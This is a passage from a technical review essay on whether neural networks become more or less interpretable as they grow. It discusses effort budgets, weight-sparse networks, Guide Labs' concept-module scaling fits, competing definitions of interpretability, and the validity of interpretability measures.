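| 0.65 | Out of reach | 260 |

Some of the SAE results described earlier are points on curves like these. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, larger dictionaries gained more from extra training tokens, and a dictionary of 32,000 features had almost stopped improving after 640 million tokens.

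The study compared Qwen3 models using one dictionary size and one token budget, and the SAE explained less of the larger model. The Llama results suggest that more tokens would change this result little, because the dictionaries had 32,000 features. Larger dictionaries might narrow or widen the gap, but the study did not try them on the Qwen3 models.

### Three ways to set the budget

If a study can test each network at only one budget, the researchers have to choose how the budget changes with network size. In the example below, the large network has 10 times as many parameters as the small one and took 100 times as much compute to train. The small network gets 50 hours in each case, and the scores come from the same invented curves.

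| Rule | Hours for the large network | Score of the small network | Score of the large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Effort in proportion to parameters | 500 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Fixed share of training compute | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Comparing networks at equal effort suits a team that has a fixed time to inspect a model, whatever its size. It is a poor way to find out what researchers could eventually understand, because the comparison may stop while the large network's score is still rising. It also doesn't settle the ranking, which reverses between 50 and 500 hours.

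Scaling effort in proportion to parameters makes sense for jobs that cover the whole network, such as describing every neuron. For a single behaviour, it may allow too much effort on large networks. In the copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits grew much more slowly than parameter counts. The rule also soon requires more work than people can do. At 50 hours per billion parameters, a network with a trillion parameters would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work.

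A study can set its interpretability budget at a fixed share of each model's training compute to test whether interpretability can keep up if developers always spend the same fraction of their resources on it. Gemma Scope used compute equal to 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute for generating distillation labels, the outputs of another model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. Including that compute would make the share smaller. Researchers' hours don't convert directly into compute, so a study that uses both needs a common unit, such as money, or has to report them separately.

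### When the work gets cheaper

Software and language models now do some of the work that researchers used to do by hand. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released a free library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, with a web interface for exploring them. The library made graphs much easier to produce, but understanding one takes a few hours of human effort.

Language models can also do some of the reading. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, GPT-5.4 rated 1,000 graphs. At three hours per graph, people would have needed 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, to read them. But GPT-5.4 only rated how interesting the graphs were, which isn't equivalent to a person's reading.

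In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes giving an agent more of the work. An expert, such as a doctor, would question a model's answer in ordinary language. The agent would turn the question into a hypothesis about the model's internals, find the parts responsible, try several corrections in parallel and check for side effects. This is a research plan, so it doesn't yet show how many hours of researchers' work an agent could replace.

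Other systems require most of their effort up front, in training. According to Barez, Predictive Concept Decoders train on about 100 million tokens of web text to predict a model's behaviour from 16 concepts at a time, and Activation Oracles train on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. After training, each additional question takes very little effort. Such a system would therefore take a lot of effort per question in a study of ten questions, but far less than human analysis in a study of a million. Barez is concerned that a system trained to predict accurately might give explanations that sound right without helping an expert notice a mistake.

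Inexpensive labour also allows many more attempts at each explanation. Suppose the scores of an explainer's descriptions of one unit follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scorer can always identify the best description, its expected advantage over the average one is 0.07 with 3 attempts, 0.16 with 25 and 0.26 with 1,000. This may account for some of the automatic explainer's lead over the human expert in the comparison by Choi and colleagues, since the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert had about 3.

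Falling costs make it hard to compare old results with new ones, especially if the newer studies also examine larger networks. Suppose a team in 2023 spent 10 hours on the small network from the earlier example, and that by 2026 the same money buys 80 hours' worth of work on the large one.

| Work done on the network | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 80 hours | 0.53 | 0.46 |

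The small network scores higher than the large one at both levels of effort, but comparing the published scores, 0.30 for the small network in 2023 and 0.46 for the large one in 2026, would suggest that the large network is easier to interpret. The surest way to avoid this error is to study the old network again with the new tools and budget. Authors can make this easier by reporting each model's input and output tokens as well as the price, as EleutherAI did, and by naming the explainer, because a stronger model may accomplish more per token.

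## Do the measures improve with size when interpretability is built into training?

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain. A team at OpenAI did this by removing most of a network's connections, and the company Guide Labs did it by making a network represent a fixed list of concepts. Both trained networks of several sizes and reported that the larger ones were more interpretable.

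### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so almost everything in one layer slightly affects each neuron in the next. Gao and colleagues trained networks in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places, so this sparsity favors keeping each concept in a few.

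The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as the string-closing task described earlier. In each task, the network chooses between two next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A search set the switches to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node left on, and they took the smallest circuit that reached their target loss. They ran the search 256 times for every combination of network and task to tune its settings. Their measure of interpretability is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of connections in the circuit.

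Circuits in a dense network were about 16 times as large as those in a sparse network with a similar loss on ordinary code, so a difference in general ability can't explain much of the gap. Some of the gap follows from the counting rule, which treats every nonzero weight as a connection. If 10 neurons feed 10 others, a dense network has 100 connections between them, while a sparse one might have five. The rule is reasonable because a person reading the dense circuit would have to account for all 100, but a smaller count doesn't show that the sparse network's neurons have clearer meanings.

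Gao and colleagues therefore worked through three simple-looking circuits by hand. In one task, the network must close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over earlier tokens and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the network close only one bracket. The network did make this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected error is better evidence of understanding than a low connection count.

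### Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights, including zeros, by widening the layers and keeping the number of layers the same. They also varied the number of nonzero weights and the amount of training.

| Change | Loss on ordinary code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
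| More training tokens | Better | Generally larger |

The second row is the result that supports building larger networks. When the same number of nonzero weights is spread over a wider network, each neuron has fewer connections and there are more possible positions for each weight. The circuit for each task shrinks, but the full network takes slightly longer to describe, because ten times as many possible positions add about $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits for every nonzero weight.

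The third row shows the opposite trend. These networks became more interpretable as total parameters increased, but generally less interpretable as training tokens increased.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a circuit still works when each node can take only two values. If it does, explaining the circuit requires describing when each node is on, but not how strongly. Wider networks, which had smaller circuits, also tended to do better on this test, although the results were noisy. Networks with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits too, but tended to do worse on the test.

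Weight-sparse networks have not stayed interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense networks of similar ability, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones, though they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They expect circuits for complex behaviours to be extremely large even if the method scales well.

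Setting the nodes outside a circuit to their average values was also a lenient test. In early experiments, the circuits performed much worse when those nodes took their values from other text instead.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when single weights matter across all the text a network was trained on, rather than in one task. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs that might pick out those tokens. One program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

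To test a program $f$, they switched the weight on only where $f$ said it mattered. Let $L$ be the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ its loss without the weight, and $L_f$ its loss with the weight on only where $f$ applies. Then

$$\text{recovery}(f)=\frac{L_{\text{off}}-L_f}{L_{\text{off}}-L},\qquad \text{score}(f)=\min\big(\text{recovery}(f),\;1-\text{recovery}(\text{not }f)\big).$$

A good program restores nearly all the lost performance, and its opposite restores almost none. A program also fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens. The researchers chose the best program for each weight on one sample of text and tested it on ten others. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose programs reliably scored at least 0.75 on the new text.

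| Network | Training text | Weights explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse | Short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design as the previous network | Short stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | Mixed text | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse networks, 12 to 31%, than this strict test supports. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs. Stronger models explained more weights, but the order of the four networks stayed the same.

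The two networks trained on stories make the cleanest comparison, because they differ mainly in sparsity. The share of explainable weights may be low in dense networks mostly because a single weight is the wrong unit for explaining them. Removing one weight from a dense network usually changes very little, and in Pythia about half of the variation in scores came from the choice of test text. The study doesn't vary the size of a sparse network on its own, so it can't show whether the share of explainable weights rises or falls with size. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest testing larger sparse networks next.

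### A fixed library of concepts

Madsen and colleagues, at Guide Labs, specified the concepts in advance. They used an automated system to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into a library of 33,732 concepts, and trained a labeller to mark which concepts appear in each passage of the training text. They then added a concept module between the network's last layer and its output. It splits the final activations $h$ into three parts:

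$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i.$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of library concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is a direction that the network learns for it. The second part, $\hat u$, has the same form but uses 101,196 additional unlabeled concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains.

The output layer computes the logit of a token $y$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with the weights $W_y$, so the logit is the sum of a library part, an unlabelled part and a residual part. A researcher can see how much each concept added to it. The sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless, because $\varepsilon$ makes up any difference, as error nodes do in an attribution graph. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on how much the residual contributes and whether the concepts mean what their labels say. The researchers randomly dropped the residual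 during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

### The four measures

Concept loss measures whether the module detects the right concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the module first combines its predictions $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at each token $t$ into the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the passage:

$$p_c=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t}),\qquad \text{concept loss}=-\frac1n\sum_{c=1}^{n}\big[y_c\log p_c+(1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\big].$$

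The label $y_c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $n$ is the number of library concepts. Lower is better, but low values are easy to get because almost every concept is absent from any one passage. If each passage contained ten concepts and all concepts were equally common, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept its average frequency would have a loss of about 0.0027. The 8-billion-parameter model's loss of about 0.002 therefore doesn't show much about detection unless it is compared with a baseline of this kind.

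Independence loss measures how much the library and unlabelled parts overlap:

$$\text{independence loss}=\frac{1}{d^2(N-1)}\,\|\Psi^\top\Phi\|_F^2.$$

The matrices $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ at $N$ tokens, with their averages subtracted, and $d$ is the number of activations in $h$. The double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The loss is 0 when the two parts have no linear relationship. Unlike a correlation, it also depends on how large the activations are. Halving both parts would reduce the loss to a sixteenth of its value without making them any more distinct, so anyone comparing the loss across model sizes has to check that the activations have a similar scale.

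Concept contribution measures how much of a prediction goes through the concepts. If the library part adds $a$ to a token's logit, the unlabelled part adds $b$ and the residual adds $r$, then

$$\text{concept contribution}=\frac{|a|+|b|}{|a|+|b|+|r|}.$$

Suppose the library part adds 5 to a token's logit, the unlabelled part subtracts 4 and the residual adds 1. The contribution is 9/10, or 0.90, although the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2. The unlabelled concepts also count in full, so a network that sent every prediction through them would score 1, even though someone would still have to work out what they mean, as with SAE features.

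Known concept alignment measures whether a concept's direction promotes suitable words. For each concept in a random sample, the researchers list the tokens whose logits $K_c$ raises most, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the concept's label. For a concept labelled "academic publishers", "ISBN" and "paperback" would fit well.

Training acts directly on all of these measures except alignment, which has no term of its own in the training objective. Concept loss and independence loss are both terms in the objective, and another term pushes the residual towards zero, which raises concept contribution.

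### Fits against compute, parameters and tokens

Madsen and colleagues added the module to networks that predict the next token and to diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. The backbones (the networks without the module) had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters. The target budgets for the networks with concept modules run from $10^{19}$ to $3.09\times10^{20}$ operations, a 31-fold range. The paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the range exceeds a thousandfold only with the 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, which took $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations.

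The researchers fitted each measure $m$ to training compute $C$, and then to parameters $P$ and tokens $D$ separately:

$$m(C)=e\pm AC^{-\beta},\qquad m(P,D)=e\pm\big(A_PP^{-\alpha}+A_DD^{-\beta}\big).$$

The constant $e$ is the limit the measure approaches. The sign is plus for the two losses, which fall towards it, and minus for the other two measures, which rise. All four measures improved with compute in both kinds of network.

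| Measure | Network | Compute exponent | $R^2$, compute only | Parameter exponent | Token exponent | $R^2$, parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Next-token | 0.385 | 0.704 | 0.093 | 0.767 | 0.945 |
| Concept loss | Diffusion | 0.054 | 0.648 | 0.427 | 1.255 | 0.893 |
| Independence loss | Next-token | 0.279 | 0.505 | 1.085 | 0.529 | 0.624 |
| Independence loss | Diffusion | 0.217 | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.659 | 0.937 |
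| Concept contribution | Next-token | 0.212 | 0.630 | 0.541 | 0.739 | 0.784 |
| Concept contribution | Diffusion | 0.134 | 0.496 | 0.441 | 2.077 | 0.883 |
| Alignment | Next-token | 0.099 | 0.557 | 2.660 | 0.154 | 0.926 |
| Alignment | Diffusion | 0.349 | 0.637 | 0.022 | 0.346 | 0.933 |

The compute exponents are poorly determined. For concept loss, the fits give exponents of 0.385 and 0.054 for the two kinds of network. With the first, halving the remaining distance to the limit takes six times as much compute, and with the second it takes about 380,000 times as much. The exponents differ so much partly because the fits place the limit at about 0.002 for one kind of network and at zero for the other. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the small models don't precisely determine several of the limits.

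Fitting parameters and tokens separately explains more of the variation than fitting compute alone. Some improvement is inevitable with five adjustable constants instead of three, but the gain is large for most measures. This makes sense because a compute-only fit predicts the same value for a large network trained briefly and a small one trained for longer if both use the same total compute.

The fitted surfaces suggest that concept loss and independence loss depend mainly on parameters, alignment mainly on tokens, and concept contribution on both. The exponents alone don't show this. For alignment in next-token networks, the parameter exponent is 2.66, so large that the parameter term is already negligible at the sizes tested and tokens account for the differences. No split of a fixed compute budget is best for all four measures, so whether a larger network is more interpretable depends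 on which measure one prefers.

### Predicting the 8-billion-parameter model

Madsen and colleagues used fits to small diffusion models to predict results for Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest training run in the fits.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
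| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that three measures came close to their predictions and that independence loss was better than predicted. That is true of the compute-only fit. But the fit on parameters and tokens, which describes the small models better, predicted an independence loss of 0.62, and the measured loss was 2.5 times as high. The compute-only fit also put the limit for this measure anywhere between 0 and 3.7, so almost any result would have been consistent with it.

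The other three predictions are better, but how close they look depends on whether the error is measured in absolute or relative terms. The compute-only fit predicted that the residual would account for 8.5% of the logit magnitude, but the actual share was 12.4%. The error on concept loss was at most 0.0004, about a fifth of the loss itself.

Steerling-8B also differs from the small models in more than size, because its training hid a growing share of the tokens. During the main run, concept loss fell early and then rose slowly, alignment peaked in the first third, and independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Only concept contribution was still improving at the end. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise in independence loss to the training schedule, which is plausible. But if alignment depends mainly on the number of training tokens, it should not have fallen as training continued.

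### Are the larger models easier to understand?

Guide Labs presents the results as evidence against the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. The results better support the narrower claim that a larger network is better at representing a fixed list of concepts.

The concept library is the same length at every network size. The smallest network has about 105 library concepts for each of the 320 activations in $h$, while the largest in the sweep has about nine for each of its 3,840. The module makes up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest network and about 4% in Steerling-8B. Small networks therefore have much less room for the library, and some of the improvement with size probably comes from having more room. Unlike an SAE's dictionary, which has to cover whatever the network has learned, the library stays the same and the network has to represent it. A larger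 network probably learns more that isn't in the library, and the unlabelled concepts or the residual would have to represent it.

Good scores on the four measures also didn't guarantee that the concepts were useful for controlling the model. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer a late version of Steerling-8B by adding a concept's direction to its activations. This brought the concept into the text more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a two-point scale), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the less common concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the model wasn't steered during training, and they added a steering phase to a later stage.

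Guide Labs designed the module, chose the measures and evaluated its own model, though the paper openly reports the steering failure and the late rise in independence loss. Outside researchers could test the claim with measures that training didn't target, such as whether people predict the model's answers better when they see its concepts. Fitting the same kind of module to ordinary networks of each size, without changing their weights, would show how much of the improvement with size depends on training the network and module together.

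### What this leaves open about ordinary networks

The improvement that Gao and colleagues found has no direct equivalent in a dense network. They added parameters while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, but in a dense network practically every added parameter is nonzero. They also found that dense circuits were about 16 times as large as sparse ones at a similar loss, but this doesn't show whether dense circuits grow or shrink as dense networks get larger.

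The Guide Labs measures can be computed only for networks with a concept module, because an ordinary network has no assigned direction for each library concept and no division into library, unlabelled and residual parts. Barez and colleagues warn that the interpretability gap may widen with scale, but they are describing AI models in general, most of which have no such module, so they and Guide Labs could both be right.

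Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense networks. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations between them. They then edited the sparse network's representation of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the edit into the dense network, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. Both networks had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary. If bridges worked at several sizes, researchers could compare how large a sparse network they need to stand in for each dense one, though the compute needed to train sparse networks would limit the sizes they could compare.

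## Is interpretability a single measurable quantity?

OpenAI's researchers counted the connections in a circuit, and Guide Labs measured how well a network represents the concepts on a list. Both reported that larger networks were more interpretable. These findings reflect the same trend only if both measures track the same property, and researchers disagree about whether such a property exists.

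### Four views of what the word refers to

One view is that interpretability is a single property of a network, which each measure captures imperfectly. The most exact version of this view defines a network's interpretability as the simplicity of its shortest faithful explanation, which Gauderis and colleagues look for. Measures can disagree without refuting this view, just as mercury and alcohol thermometers can give slightly different readings of the same temperature. However, the length of an explanation depends partly on the reader, so the definition based on explanation length gives a single number only for a particular reader.

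Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several distinct ideas:

- Simulatability means that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency means that we understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it always reaches the same solution.
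- Post-hoc explanation means getting useful information from a model, such as a written justification or a list of similar cases, without necessarily learning how it works.

Lipton's best argument is that a model can have one kind of interpretability and lack another. A linear model outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, and its training is well understood. But nobody can work through a linear model with a million inputs, and if engineers built those inputs from complicated formulas, the weights have no intuitive meaning. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than such a model.

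Even simulatability can be measured in two ways, by the size of the whole model or by the work needed to follow one decision, and these can grow at different rates. For example, a full decision tree that asks 10 yes-or-no questions per decision contains 1,023 questions in total, while one that asks 11 contains 2,047. The larger tree is about twice as much to read but takes only a tenth more work to follow for one decision.

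A third view is that interpretability depends on the reader and the purpose as well as the model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms, and notes that people's needs differ. A doctor at a bedside needs the reason for one decision within minutes, while a scientist may spend days looking for general patterns. An expert may prefer a larger model to a smaller one if the larger one confirms facts they already know.

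Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. An application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as a forced choice between two images. A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy instead of people. They consider this kind most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy. Explanation scores from language models, downstream loss, circuit size and description length are all functionally grounded.

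The most radical view is that researchers should stop using the word "interpretability" and report how well people do specific tasks, such as finding a fault or predicting a failure. Researchers can check whether a person found the fault without first agreeing on a theory of explanation. Lipton asks only that every claim about interpretability fix a specific definition. Barez and colleagues distinguish a "pragmatic" orientation, which organises research around proxy tasks, from an "ambitious" one, which aims to understand the mechanism completely.

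Doshi-Velez and Kim raise a strong objection to relying on tasks alone. They argue that people need explanations because they can't write down everything they want from a system. If they could list every possible failure, they would test for each one. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so the pattern in the records was real, and testing the model on more of the same records would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients less care. A fixed set of tasks would reveal this fault only if someone had thought to test for it.

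Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested finding out how many properties there are by making a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method of explanation, and people's performance in the cells. The same table could have a column for each network. Suppose people can explain a single answer 60% of the time with a small network and 30% with a large one, and can find a hidden fault 40% of the time in the small network and 20% in the large one. One number per network is enough to describe these results, because people do twice as well with the small network on both tasks. If people instead find the fault in the large network 70% of the time, describing each network takes two numbers. Filling in the table would take a lot of work, since every cell requires an experiment with people.

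### Explanations can be good in several ways

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to set out explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, that give reason to prefer one explanation to another. They then compare interpretability methods on each virtue. This approach scores explanations, not networks directly, and a network is interpretable to the extent that somebody can find explanations of it with these virtues.

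One of their distinctions directly affects comparisons of size. Gauderis and colleagues, who adopt it, say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. For example, a network might output the larger of two numbers. One explanation is that it subtracts the second number from the first and checks the sign. Another is that it gives more attention to the larger number and copies it. Both explanations predict every output correctly, so only a comparison with the activations can show which one describes the network.

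A large network could be easy to interpret in the behavioural sense but hard to interpret in the explanatory sense. If it almost always answers arithmetic questions correctly, "it gives the right answer" predicts its behaviour very well but doesn't explain how it calculates. A small network that makes many mistakes has no such simple description.

### What a single quantity would require

Measurement theory separates a construct, such as anxiety or intelligence, from the observable measures researchers use for it. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) summarises two tests for a measure. Convergent validity means that the measure correlates with measures of related concepts, and discriminant validity means that it doesn't merely track a nuisance factor. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) adds that if acceptable procedures disagree systematically, scientists should treat the disagreement as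 a measurement failure rather than noise. These ideas lead to three requirements for measuring interpretability across model sizes.

**The measures must agree on rankings.** Suppose that detection scores put three networks in the order A, B, C, while circuit sizes put them in the order A, C, B. The measures agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs:

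$$\tau=\frac{2-1}{3}\approx0.33.$$

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports that a model can fit the scores people assign and still fail to preserve their order. For example, if people rate two networks 3.0 and 3.1 and a measure gives them 3.1 and 3.0, the average error is only 0.1, but the ranking is reversed.

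**The ranking must stay the same when the procedure changes.** Suppose a small network scores higher than a large one on Wikipedia and lower on general web text. If both are reasonable texts to test on, each ranking depends on the choice of text as well as on the networks.

To compare networks of different sizes, we need a score that means the same thing at every size. Suppose two networks both score 0.80, but someone who understood neither network would score 0.50 on the small one's test and 0.70 on the large one's. The equal scores would then reflect very different amounts of understanding.

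Which of two networks has the higher average interpretability can depend on the scale used to score their units. Suppose that in a forced-choice experiment, people's accuracy is 0.72 on both units of a small network, and 0.50 and 0.90 on the two units of a large one. The small network has the higher average accuracy, 0.72 against 0.70. Converting each accuracy into the gap $d$ from the earlier model of two-choice tests reverses the order, with averages of 0.82 for the small network and 0.91 for the large one. Accuracy and $d$ rank individual units identically, but to average scores, a researcher also has to know whether a rise in accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 is as large a gain in interpretability as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

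### How the existing measures do

Changing the judge affects rankings fairly little if the judge is capable, while changing the text affects them more. Paulo and Belrose had a person and five language models do the same intruder test on 56 SAE features. The person's scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.84 with those of the four stronger models and at 0.64 with those of Llama 3.1 8B. In experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, the highest-scoring features changed with the corpus and the random draw.

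Agreement between measures is worse. As dictionaries grow, explanation scores and the fraction of loss recovered generally rise, while the separation of concepts gets worse in most of the designs that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't change the subject model, so a measure of the subject model alone wouldn't change either. Using the best score over all dictionaries as the single figure would require deciding which measure to maximise, because the measures do best with different dictionaries. The four Guide Labs measures have a similar problem, because some depend mainly on parameters and others mainly on training tokens.

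Measures with the same name don't always agree. *DocXEval* (2026) compares how different faithfulness measures rank methods of explaining models that read documents. Five of the measures correlated strongly with each other, and two correlated with none of the others. Those two were also unreliable, so they may have disagreed because of noise rather than because they measured a different property. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits and found that all three faithfulness scores it tested sometimes rated the circuit that did worse on held-out behaviour as more faithful. With one of the scores, such errors were more common among circuits from pretrained models than among those from partly synthetic ones. The paper doesn't attribute this to model size, because the two groups also differed in their tasks and candidate circuits.

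There is direct evidence that a score can mean different things in different networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* repeated Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice test on two of its networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range. The mid-range images carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so people should have been right about half the time.

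| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original experiment | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | about 26 points |
| Difference as a share of the room left above the control | 57% | 57% |

People could still see what the units did not respond to and choose by elimination. The researchers report differences of 23 and 27 points and conclude that correcting for the baseline reverses the ranking. But the two networks are equal in the last row, which divides each difference by the room for improvement. Arguably, the whole baseline shouldn't be subtracted either, because knowing what a unit ignores is a kind of understanding. The experiment is good evidence that raw accuracies aren't comparable between networks, but it doesn't establish which of these two is more interpretable.

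### Three measures on the same six networks

The main study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* is the strongest evidence for a single quantity. It covers six vision transformers, of which two are supervised models trained on labelled photographs and four are foundation models trained on unlabelled images or on images with text. The researchers trained an SAE with 38 active features on each network's final representation. They then chose 559 photographs, the same for all six networks, and took the three features that mattered most to each network's decision on each photograph.

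Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where it is active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility, using a model that compares text with images, and for agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions were. Their analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

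| Network | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The chance level is 50 for location scores and 0.19 for plausibility scores. Across the six networks, the correlations between the location, plausibility and agreement scores were 0.80 to 0.84. The researchers conclude that the scores measure a stable property of the networks' representations and not an artefact of one task.

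That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on only six networks. With so few, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. The three measures also share the same features and reference images, and two of them score the same descriptions, so some agreement is expected. All three were higher for networks whose features are active in small, well-defined regions of an image. Such localized activity may be what makes a feature understandable, as the researchers believe, but the pattern could also result from their method, which shows people heatmaps.

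The participants' confidence was only weakly related to the quality of their descriptions. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on location and agreement. Ranking the networks only by whether people said they understood the features would have put it first.

### Does a higher score make an explanation more useful?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the explanation scores of SAEs with their performance on a practical task, steering a model's writing. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, varying the SAEs' design and number of active features. The explanation score was a language model's accuracy in a detection test. The steering score combined ratings of whether the text included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

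Kendall's tau between the two scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The SAE with the higher explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. Tau was highest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active features, and slightly negative with about 520. It showed no steady trend with the size of the subject model, at 0.22 for the smallest, 0.46 for the middle one and 0.31 for the largest.

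The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token probabilities. This improved steering by 53% over the best existing selection method, and the relationship with explanation scores disappeared. One reason may be that this second analysis compared explanation scores with the gain in steering. An SAE that already steered well had less room to improve, which would weaken the relationship.

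Steering doesn't test whether an explanation helps someone find a fault. One test in the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues comes closer, because it involves correcting a classifier that has learned to rely on gender, but the researchers already know which fault to remove. On that test, larger dictionaries mostly did worse even as their explanation scores rose. A high explanation score is therefore modest evidence that features will be useful for steering and poor evidence that they will help remove a known bias.

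### Comparing networks without a single scale

Two networks can still be ranked when one is better on every measure. In the table of six vision networks, the location, plausibility and agreement scores give the same order for 11 of the 15 pairs. If the three measures were unrelated, they would all agree on only about four. Both supervised networks beat all four foundation models on all three measures, and no choice of weights could reverse this.

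This method has two weaknesses. Some margins are tiny, such as 80.3 against 79.7 for the location scores of ViT-S and CLIP, so a repeat of the experiment could change them. Adding measures also leaves fewer pairs of networks in a definite order. If participants' confidence counts as a fourth measure, only six ordered pairs remain. Researchers have to justify each measure they include, since even a poor one can make two networks incomparable.

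ViT-S and ViT-B are the only pair here that differ mainly in size. ViT-B, the larger network, did better on location and agreement, and the two were practically equal on plausibility. Because this is a single pair, examined only at the final representation, it is only weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

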